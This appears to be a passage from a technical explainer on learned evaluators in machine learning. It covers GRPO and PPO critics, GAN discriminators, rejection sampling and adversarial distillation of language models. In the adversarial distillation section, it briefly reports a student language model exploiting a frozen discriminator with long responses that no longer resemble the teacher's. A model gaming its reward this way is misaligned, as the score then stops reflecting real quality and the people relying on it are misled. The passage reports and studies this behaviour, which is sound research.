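*DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced the model in that test, had already dropped the critic, and it gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the model it evaluates, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every fragment when only the last one earns a reward.

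Its replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the rest:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three were correct and one wrong, the correct ones would get +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer outcome always gets the advantage further from zero. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

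The group's mean and V(s) at the start of an answer both estimate the reward that the current policy earns on the question. GRPO computes its estimate from fresh answers, so the estimate can't lag behind a changing policy as a critic's can. But GRPO needs many complete answers per question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and it gives every fragment of an answer the same advantage, so training on a correct answer also reinforces any pointless detour in it.

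In those experiments, GRPO raised the model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. It removed the critic but still relied on a second learned evaluator, the reward model. Later developers often combined GRPO with a mechanical check of the final answer, which leaves no learned evaluator in the training loop. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community largely gave up critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO in 2025.

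The shared advantage is a bigger problem in long tasks, where an agent may click through web pages or run dozens of commands but is scored only once, at the end. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that GRPO then can't separate the critical actions from the irrelevant ones. The paper also says that learned value estimates are highly biased in such tasks, so bringing back an ordinary critic would not obviously help.

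### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance studied why PPO failed on long reasoning. In their experiments, the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores dropped. The researchers traced this to two faults in how developers usually train the critic.

One problem was the critic's starting point. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score complete answers and tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, whatever its quality, and nearly every step has a positive δ. An early fragment's advantage adds up the δs of the steps after it, so the earliest fragments get the largest advantages, which pushed the model towards short answers. To fix this, Yuan and colleagues first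 hold the language model fixed and train the critic on the final rewards of the model's answers.

The other fault was setting λ to 0.95, which is common in robotics. The weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end, so 100 fragments back it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Long reasoning runs to thousands of fragments, and for most of them the critic learned almost entirely from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, so that every prediction was trained on the actual result. They kept λ slightly below 1 for the actor, which is more sensitive to noise.

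They tested the combination, VC-PPO, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Without the separate λ for the critic, VC-PPO solved 29.4%, less than GRPO, which has no critic. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

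*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further by setting the actor's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 l), where l is the length of the answer. An answer of 1,000 fragments gets a λ of 0.98 and one of 10,000 gets 0.998, so the final reward keeps its influence in long answers. On AIME 2024, plain PPO scored 5, the critic-free method DAPO 50 and VAPO 60. VAPO's score fell to 11 without the critic's preliminary training, to 33 without the separate λ and to 45 without the length rule.

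The ten-point lead over DAPO probably overstates what the critic contributes, because four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO don't involve the critic. One of these, extra training to imitate the model's own correct answers, was not borrowed from DAPO, and VAPO scored 54 without it. But the collapse to 11 does show how badly a poorly initialised critic can damage an otherwise working system.

### When a critic is worth its cost

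Most of these comparisons used a single batch size (the number of answers or episodes used for each update of the actor). Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better method often depends on batch size.

Their explanation is that a larger batch averages away noise but leaves bias in place. They measure how well an estimated gradient points along the true one by its cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of B episodes, this is on average about

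c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach and ν measures the noise. A critic typically lowers both. For instance, let PPO have c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000 they reach 0.80 and 0.91, and the lines cross at about 2,100. On simulated robots, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes, the formula predicted the measured similarities closely.

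The language models followed the same pattern. With a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but no version of PPO beat it at 1,024 or 4,096. A 4-billion-weight agent that did tasks by typing commands in a terminal scored up to 5.9 points higher with PPO than with GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At 2,048, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

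The critic saved computing time only when batches were small. For the terminal agent, PPO with 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 episodes per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. So a direct check on finished answers can replace the critic when a developer can run enough episodes per batch. Longer tasks require more episodes. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot with episodes of 200 steps, the versions of PPO that relied less on the critic's intermediate predictions still led at 65,536 episodes per batch.

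These critics had information that a self-evaluating model would lack. On mathematics problems, the critic saw the reference answer and a worked solution, and on terminal tasks it saw the tests that would grade the result. The actor saw none of these. The terminal results also come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The critics in VC-PPO, VAPO and Wei and colleagues' experiments all kept learning from new outside rewards as the actor changed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests what happens when those rewards stop. It takes an actor and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes the critic, calibrates its scores and continues training the actor with those scores as the only reward. With answers limited to 5,120 fragments, this reportedly matched PPO with a real answer check while using far fewer resources. A good critic can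 evidently go without new corrections for a while, though this one had already learned from a verifier. Like a critic with a fixed dataset, a frozen critic gets no new rewards to learn from, so if training leads the actor to a kind of wrong answer that the critic overrates, the critic will keep overrating it.

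## How does a GAN's discriminator judge the generator?

A critic learns from rewards, but a network that generates pictures usually has none, because nobody can write a rule that scores how convincing a face looks. There are plenty of real pictures, though. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training a second network to tell real pictures from generated ones, and using its outputs to train the first.

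### Two networks with opposite objectives

The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. A single quantity measures how well the discriminator is doing:

V(D,G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average (E) is over real images and the second is over random inputs to the generator. V reaches its maximum, 0, when D gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. Training adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G to lower it. This is a minimax game because the ideal generator minimises the highest V that any discriminator could reach against it.

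In each round of training, the program first shows the discriminator a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V. It then holds the discriminator fixed, generates a new batch and adjusts the generator's weights to lower V. Training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would take too much computation and, on a limited set of images, would make the discriminator overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used one discriminator step per generator step. The discriminator then stays near its best as long as the generator changes slowly, much as a critic can keep up with a slowly changing actor.

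The generator never receives a real image as input. It learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how much D would change if that pixel were slightly lighter or darker. This is far more informative than the score alone. The robot-control actors that Fujimoto and colleagues studied learn from their critics in the same way.

In practice the generator's objective needs a change. Early in training its images are obvious fakes, and D might give them a 0.01 probability of being real. If D computes this probability by applying the usual sigmoid function to a raw score, a tiny rise in the score changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times as much, but log D by 0.99 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point and a much stronger gradient at the start. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss.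 According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the minimax version is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

### The best possible discriminator

Write p(x) for the probability of an image x among the real images and q(x) for its probability among the generated ones. The image contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best discriminator is

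D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

With this discriminator in place, V becomes

V(D*,G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p,q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions, p and q, differ. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of p and q from their mixture m = (p + q)/2, where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. JSD is 0 when p and q are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap.

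So if the discriminator were always optimal, lowering V would bring the generated distribution closer to the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training then converges to q = p if each update can change q directly. Real updates change the weights of a neural network, which the proof doesn't cover.

### What the score measures

Suppose that half the real images are of type A and half of type B, and that the generator makes 90% A and 10% B. Suppose also that each generated image, taken by itself, is as good as a real one of its type. Then

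D*(A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36

D*(B) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

B scores more than twice as high because the generator makes too few Bs, not because they are better made than the As. If training now overshoots and the generator makes only 30% A, D*(B) falls to about 0.42 and D*(A) rises from 0.36 to 0.625, even for identical images.

The score can even favour worse images. If 10% of the real photographs are blurred and only 2% of the generated ones are, the best discriminator, D*, gives a blurred image 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83, and a sharp one about 0.48. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes D* as a reflection of the local balance between the densities of real and generated data. This seems right, because the score compares how common such images are in the training data with how common they are in the generator's current output.

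If training succeeds completely, p equals q and D* is 0.5 for every image, so the discriminator no longer distinguishes between any two outputs. A critic's temporal-difference error also fades as its predictions become accurate, but its value estimates still separate good states from bad ones. A constant 0.5 doesn't show that the images are good, since a discriminator that has learned nothing would return it too. A generator that reproduced the training images exactly, in the right proportions, would also bring the score to 0.5.

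### An actor that cannot affect its reward

In both GANs and actor-critic systems, one network has access to outside information (real images or rewards), and the other learns only through the first. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) constructed an exact correspondence between the two in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*.

"Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods" (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes an environment in which the actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then chooses at random whether to show the critic that image or a real one. The reward is 1 if the image is real and 0 if the actor made it. A critic that learns to predict the reward from the image is a discriminator. The actor has to be "blind" to which image the environment will show, because otherwise it could copy the real one. A few further changes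 make the match with a GAN exact, such as giving the critic the GAN's classification loss and preventing the actor from learning from rounds that show a real image.

The actor in this game can't influence its reward. A random choice sets the reward to 1 or 0 whatever the actor draws, so the true value of every policy is 0.5 and the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic learns only from examples, and can only pick up features that predict the reward. If real images have sharper edges, the critic scores sharp edges highly and the actor starts to draw them. The reward doesn't rise, and the critic soon stops scoring them highly. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this.

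In ordinary actor-critic learning, a more accurate critic helps the actor earn more reward, whereas a GAN's discriminator and generator push the same quantity in opposite directions. The discriminator also doesn't learn from its own predictions, because the game has no next state and its target is always a known label, real or generated. In a fully observable environment, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, but a generator has to keep producing varied outputs in the right proportions.

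Old experience is also less useful to a discriminator than to a critic. An actor-critic system can store past actions and their results and reuse them to train the critic. Pfau and Vinyals tried storing old generated images for the discriminator and couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions. This may be because, with old images in the mixture, q in the formula for D* describes an average of past generators, so the score no longer compares the data with current output.

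### Why training fails

A GAN's discriminator can be too accurate for the generator to learn from it. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, observe that natural images fill only a minute part of the space of possible pixel values. Real and generated images are like two thin sheets in a room, which may be very close but almost never coincide. They prove that a perfect discriminator exists for such sheets, with a value of 1 on the real sheet and 0 on the generated one. This discriminator is flat around almost every image, so its gradient there is zero and the generator learns nothing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions stays at log 2 however close the sheets are.

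Researchers took an early image GAN at three stages of training, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in under 50 steps, even when the generator's images were already remarkably good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and in nearly all cases updates based on it made the images worse. Developers therefore had to decide how much to train the discriminator.

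GAN training can also fail to converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN that has only two parameters, θ and ψ. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's raw score for a number x is ψx, a straight line with slope ψ. If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the discriminator learns a negative slope, which gives 1 a lower score than 0, and the generator moves θ towards 0. The slope keeps getting steeper until θ reaches 0, where ψ is −1, so the generator overshoots the correct answer. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats on the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters circle the solution for ever. With ordinary steps that update both networks at once, they spiral outwards.

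Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalizing the discriminator's slope at the real data makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution, both in this game and in more general GANs. Giving the networks different learning speeds, which is how Konda and Tsitsiklis made actor-critic learning converge, doesn't help here. A critic has a correct value to learn for each policy, but the discriminator in this game has no best slope unless θ is exactly 0, because a steeper slope always separates θ from 0 better.

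In mode collapse, the generator produces only one or a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. In the two-type example, if D*(A) = 0.36 and D*(B) = 0.83 are held fixed, the generator's best response is to make only B. The updated discriminator then scores B at 0.33 and A at 1, so the best response becomes making only A. The scores are correct each time, but a generator that optimizes fully against each fixed discriminator never reaches an even mixture.

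The non-saturating loss adds to the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, this loss has the same gradient as KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p,q). The first term penalizes implausible images heavily and missing types hardly at all. In the example, KL(q‖p) is 0.69 for a generator that makes only As, but infinite for one that gets the mixture right and makes 1% nonsense images that never occur in the data. This may explain why GANs became known for sharp pictures with too little variety. Pfau and Vinyals list minibatch discrimination as a common remedy. The discriminator judges a whole batch together, so it can easily detect a batch of near-identical faces.

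### A score based on distance

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed what the discriminator measures from the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance. If the real and generated distributions are piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line at position 0 and the generated data on a parallel line at position θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't show which way to move the generated line.

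The discriminator now returns an unrestricted number f(x) in place of a probability, and training raises

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

subject to a limit on how steep f can be. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that with a steepness limit of 1 the maximum equals the Wasserstein distance. Without the limit, f could raise the difference for ever just by multiplying all its scores. Arjovsky and colleagues call this network a critic because, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains, it isn't trained to classify. It doesn't predict reward either, so it is still a discriminator in the sense used so far.

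In a Wasserstein GAN, a better-trained discriminator gives the generator a more reliable gradient, so developers no longer have to limit its training. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the discriminator for five steps for every generator step. They compared this method with a standard GAN on small images of bedrooms, using three generator designs. The standard GAN failed to learn with one design and showed heavy mode collapse with another, while the Wasserstein GAN produced usable images with all three and showed no sign of collapse. The Wasserstein GAN's loss also fell as its images improved, whereas the corresponding estimate in the standard GAN often stayed flat or rose.

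That loss describes the whole distribution, and the score of a single image still depends on which images the generator overproduces. In the two-type example, let d be the distance between A and B. The quantity to maximise is 0.4 × (f(B) − f(A)), so the best f scores B higher than A by d. The gap would be the same if the generator made 51% A, and at exactly 50% every f would be equally good. The loss falls from 0.4d to 0.01d to 0 across these three cases, so it tracks the generator's progress, but the gap between the two types' scores does not depend on how well either is made.

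The scale of the loss depends on the discriminator's architecture, so Arjovsky and colleagues say they don't offer it as a way to compare models. They enforced the steepness limit by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they call "clearly terrible". A later version penalises slopes that differ from 1. Mescheder and colleagues showed that neither version always converges when the discriminator gets a fixed number of steps per generator step.

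### R3GAN

By the early 2020s many researchers regarded GANs as too unreliable to be worth using. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that poor losses and outdated networks caused much of this unreliability. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate all real images from all generated ones, and a single boundary may do that. The generator can then move every sample just past the boundary at one point, which is mode collapse. Their system, R3GAN, has a discriminator that scores images in pairs. The loss depends on the difference between a generated image's score and a real image's score, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real image.

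Earlier work had shown that this paired loss has no local minima where the generator is stuck leaving out some types of image. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on it can still fail to converge, but that adding a slope penalty, on either real images (R1) or generated ones (R2), guarantees convergence from a starting point near the solution. This guarantee doesn't cover the start of training, when the generator is far from the solution.

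Their experiment on a set with 1,000 equally common types of image showed this. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the paired loss and the classic loss, although the theory would allow R1 alone. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the generator produced only 693 of the types with the classic loss, compared with all 1,000 with the paired loss.

Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75, while StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, scored 3.78. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, R3GAN scored 2.09 at 64 × 64 pixels. EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 and needed 79 passes through its network per image, while R3GAN needed one. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety, was 0.59, slightly below the roughly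 0.63 of many diffusion models.

The new loss contributed less directly to these scores than the theory might suggest. In shorter test runs on the faces, a stripped-down StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. Changing the loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modernising the networks brought it down to 7.05, slightly better than the full StyleGAN2's 7.52. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new networks possible. They had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text, where GANs had fallen furthest behind.

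### GANs and diffusion models in 2026

Diffusion models have taken over most image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. It trains towards a fixed target and needs no discriminator. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (Martorella, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) calls diffusion and its close relative flow matching a leading paradigm. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) no longer counts GANs as the frontier, but says they remain the method of choice when speed and fine control matter more than following detailed instructions.

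GANs score worse than diffusion models on image quality, but the gap is not enormous. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, *Neon* (2025) reports an FID of 2.30 for the GAN StyleGAN-XL and 1.06 for the diffusion model REPA-UCGM, which needs 80 passes per image. StyleGAN-XL's score may overstate its quality, because its discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a network too. GANs are more clearly behind on variety. *CADMA* (2026) tested 11 generators on the same task, using its own measure of how much of the real distribution each one covers. Diffusion models averaged 0.708 and GANs 0.527.

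Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, blame instability and poor scaling for the decline of GANs. They suggest that training is unstable partly because the discriminator checks only whether the generated images as a whole match the data. The loss doesn't depend on which random input produces which image, so the generator can keep drifting among endless equally good pairings. To favour one pairing, they add a penalty on the distance between each random input and its image, and gradually weaken it during training. A standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, diverged in ordinary GAN training but worked with this penalty. It reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels in a single pass, and a 112-layer version reached 1.94.

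Discriminators are also used in diffusion systems. Cutting the number of steps tends to blur the images, and Lin and colleagues report that many of the best few-step models still use adversarial training as a final refinement. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds a GAN loss to diffusion models after their normal training, but only at steps with little enough noise for the model's prediction to look like an image. Adding a discriminator can also bring back the instability of GAN training. In the experiments of *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026), an earlier hybrid called Diffusion-GAN improved at first but began to diverge after about 1.3 million training steps. The paper's own hybrid stayed stable and learned faster than a version without a discriminator.

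## Can a discriminator be used to select or improve outputs?

After training a GAN, developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) asked whether the discriminator could still improve the generator's images. They suggest several reasons why it might hold useful information that training should have passed on to the generator. Developers may stop training too early, and real networks don't meet the assumptions of the convergence proofs. Producing a distribution of images may also be harder than noticing that a set of images doesn't match it, much as language models often check facts better than they recall them.

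### Discarding images in the right proportions

For the best discriminator, D* = p/(p + q), so its score gives the ratio of an image's frequency in the real data (p) to its frequency in the generator's output (q):

D*/(1 − D*) = p/q

A program can therefore draw images from the generator and accept each with probability (p/q)/M, where M is the largest value of p/q. Each kind of image then enters the accepted set at a rate of q × (p/q)/M = p/M, which is proportional to its rate in the real data.

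The earlier generator makes 90% type A and 10% type B, while the real data are half and half. The ratio p/q is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for B, so M is 5. The program accepts every B and one A in nine. Out of 1,000 images, it keeps 100 of each type and discards 800. This restores the even mixture, but it wouldn't work if the generator never made a B, because an acceptance rule can only select from the images the generator makes.

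Accepting images at random with these probabilities works better than using a fixed cutoff. Keeping only images that score above 0.5 would keep every B and no A. Azadi and colleagues tested both rules on points from 25 clusters, and the cutoff lost five clusters completely even with a well-trained discriminator. Their method, random acceptance, raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% and still covered nearly all 25 clusters.

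The formula assumes that the discriminator is optimal for the final generator and that the generator can produce everything in the real data. Neither is true for photographs. Azadi and colleagues point out that real and generated photographs may overlap so little that an optimal discriminator would give almost every generated image a ratio of zero, and the program would reject them all. They speculate that an imperfect discriminator still separates good images from bad ones, even when neither kind would occur in the real data. If so, the method works on photographs partly because the discriminator isn't optimal.

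Azadi and colleagues also had to make the program less strict, because in one set of 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They shifted all the scores so that the program accepted a reasonable share of the images. After the shift, the images with the highest ratios all had acceptance probabilities near 1, so the program no longer corrected the proportions among them.

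### Why researchers use outside measures

The discriminator's scores can't show how much this selection helped, because the discriminator made the selection. They also can't be used to compare two GANs, because each discriminator learned to detect the faults of its own generator. Azadi and colleagues instead used two standard measures that rely on Inception, a network other researchers had trained to classify photographs.

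The Inception Score is

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

where p(y|x) is the probability that Inception assigns to class y for image x, and p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the generated images. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1, when all images get the same class probabilities, to 1,000, when Inception is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly over the classes.

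To compute the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), the measure reported for R3GAN, a program passes real and generated images through Inception and records the activity of one of its inner layers as a list of numbers, called features. It then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set, and the distance

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature this is just (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

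Azadi and colleagues applied their method to an improved version of SAGAN, then the leading GAN on ImageNet. The Inception Score rose from 62.4 to 76.1 and the FID fell from 14.8 to 13.6 (their abstract gives 13.75). Images with high acceptance probabilities looked better and were usually easier for Inception to classify, although a few that it couldn't classify had high acceptance probabilities.

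Both measures miss some failures. The Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones, so a generator that made only one recognisable picture per class could get a perfect 1,000. FID would detect that, but it compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 equally often in real images. If the same feature is 0 in half the generated images, +1.41 in a quarter and −1.41 in the rest, the means and standard deviations match and the distance is 0, even though none of the generated values occur in real images. A generator that copied its training images would also get an excellent FID. Human raters notice errors such as a hand with six fingers, but they see only a small sample, so they can easily overlook copied images or missing types of image.

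Later methods use the discriminator to change outputs as well as to reject them. Some methods listed in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023), such as discriminator-driven latent sampling, follow the discriminator's gradient to adjust the random numbers from which the generator makes an image. This can improve an image that rejection sampling would discard, but it takes more computation per image.

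### Why text blocks the gradient

An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which measures how the score would change if a pixel were slightly lighter. Text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and moving the numbers for "cat" slightly in the direction of the gradient gives numbers that match no word. The random draw that picks each word also has no useful derivative, so the gradient can't pass through it to the generator's weights.

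Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, avoided the problem by using the discriminator's score as a reward. Each word counts as an action, and the generator earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the finished text is real. The REINFORCE algorithm needs only the size of the reward, so nothing has to pass back through the words. Because the discriminator could judge only complete texts, the generator finished each partial text several times, and the average score became the value of the latest word. (VinePPO later estimated values in the same way.)

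The generator learned to predict real text before adversarial training began. This second stage was unstable if the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, because it was then learning from the discriminator's outdated, misleading scores.

In one test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether people or machines had written each of 60 four-line poems. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those by an ordinary language model. SeqGAN's score was close to that of the real poems, but the test used only 20 poems from each source, all 20 characters long, and did not measure variety.

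### A tuned language model beats text GANs

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, objected that the papers on SeqGAN and most of its successors reported only the quality of the generated sentences. An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality if its temperature is lowered. The program divides the model's raw score for each word by the temperature α before converting the scores to probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at α = 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at α = 0.5, so the model chooses unlikely words less often.

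SeqGAN's synthetic test shows that measuring quality alone can be misleading. Its training text came from a known random model, so researchers could compute exactly how improbable each generated text was under that model (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best later GAN scored 6.91. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, but at 0.001 it writes the same sequence every time.

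Caccia and colleagues compared the models at many temperatures, measuring quality and variety. Their measures for news sentences included BLEU, which rises as more of the generated word sequences also occur in real text, and Self-BLEU, which rises as generated sentences resemble one another more. LeakGAN, one of the strongest text GANs, scored 0.27 on BLEU and 0.51 on Self-BLEU. The language model, at a temperature of 0.8, scored 0.32 and 0.41, which is better on both measures. At every level of variety, the language model matched or beat all the GANs they tested. They had tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only a sixth as many of the language model, so the GAN's worse results weren't due to less tuning.

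Adversarial training seems to have made the text less varied without otherwise improving it much. As soon as the generator began training on the discriminator's rewards, the variety of its output dropped sharply. The best GANs also had the smallest learning rates and a lot of ordinary training beforehand, so the discriminator had changed them least.

Caccia and colleagues also trained a discriminator on the language model's output and used it to discard low-scoring sentences, leaving the language model unchanged. Even the best of 100 discriminator configurations barely improved the trade-off between quality and variety. Selection of this kind had worked on ImageNet, but the small discriminators of the time may have been able to detect more faults in a GAN's images than in a language model's sentences.

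*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between GANs and language models without ordinary pretraining. Its GAN was slightly better than a language model on one measure of overall consistency, but worse at keeping neighbouring words consistent.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

Adversarial training of language models returned in the 2020s, with both the generator and the discriminator starting as capable language models. Such a discriminator can read a question and reason about an answer. An early example is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024. In each round, the model answers questions that already have human-written answers. Training then raises the probability of the human answers relative to the model's own, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. SPIN has no separate discriminator, because it scores an answer by how much the answer's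 probability changes from one version of the model to the next. The training signal disappears once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, so the human data limit how much the method can improve the model.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the human answers with those of a stronger model, the teacher. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), is for teachers such as GPT-5-Chat that return text but keep their probabilities private. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score. It reads a question and a response, and learns to score the teacher's response above the student's by minimising

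−log σ(D(teacher) − D(student))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's is 2 points higher. The student learns by GRPO, with the discriminator's score as the reward, and the discriminator keeps learning from the student's new responses.

With GPT-4o as the judge, GAD raised the score of a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 student from 50.0 to 52.1 on a test of chat questions, compared with 50.6 for plain imitation of the teacher's text. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The student is unlikely to have really surpassed its teacher, so differences of this size are probably weak evidence of quality. Human ratings gave stronger support. In almost all comparisons, raters preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

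GAD's discriminator has to keep learning to remain a useful reward. When Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Even an accurate score would measure only how closely a response resembles those of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so it could reward the student for copying the teacher's mistakes.

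Later papers report further problems with adversarial distillation. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student responses the discriminator learned from, just as a GAN's score depends on what its generator currently makes. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) traces the main problem to how scores are converted into advantages. One likely cause is that GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so two responses that score 2.00 and 2.01 get advantages as far apart as two that score 0 and 4. *TAD* (2026) applies adversarial distillation to robots, using a teacher's recorded runs. For language models, *SODA* (2026) still describes plain imitation as the dominant approach when only the teacher's text is available.

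### Comparing answers in pairs

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used expert answers to teach a language model to reason. In their method, RARO, the same model, with the same weights, acts as both generator and discriminator. The generator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The discriminator, which they call a critic, sees the question with an expert answer and a generated one, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The discriminator earns a reward for picking the expert answer, the generator earns one when the discriminator picks the generated answer, and both get partial rewards for a tie.

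Comparing answers in pairs addresses a weakness of ordinary discriminators, which see one answer at a time. As the generator improves, an ordinary discriminator ends up guessing, and its guesses become noisy rewards. A discriminator that sees two answers together can call a tie when they are equally good. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the DeepMath set of mathematics problems, RARO scored 41.3%, compared with 36.9% without pairs and 38.6% without ties, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

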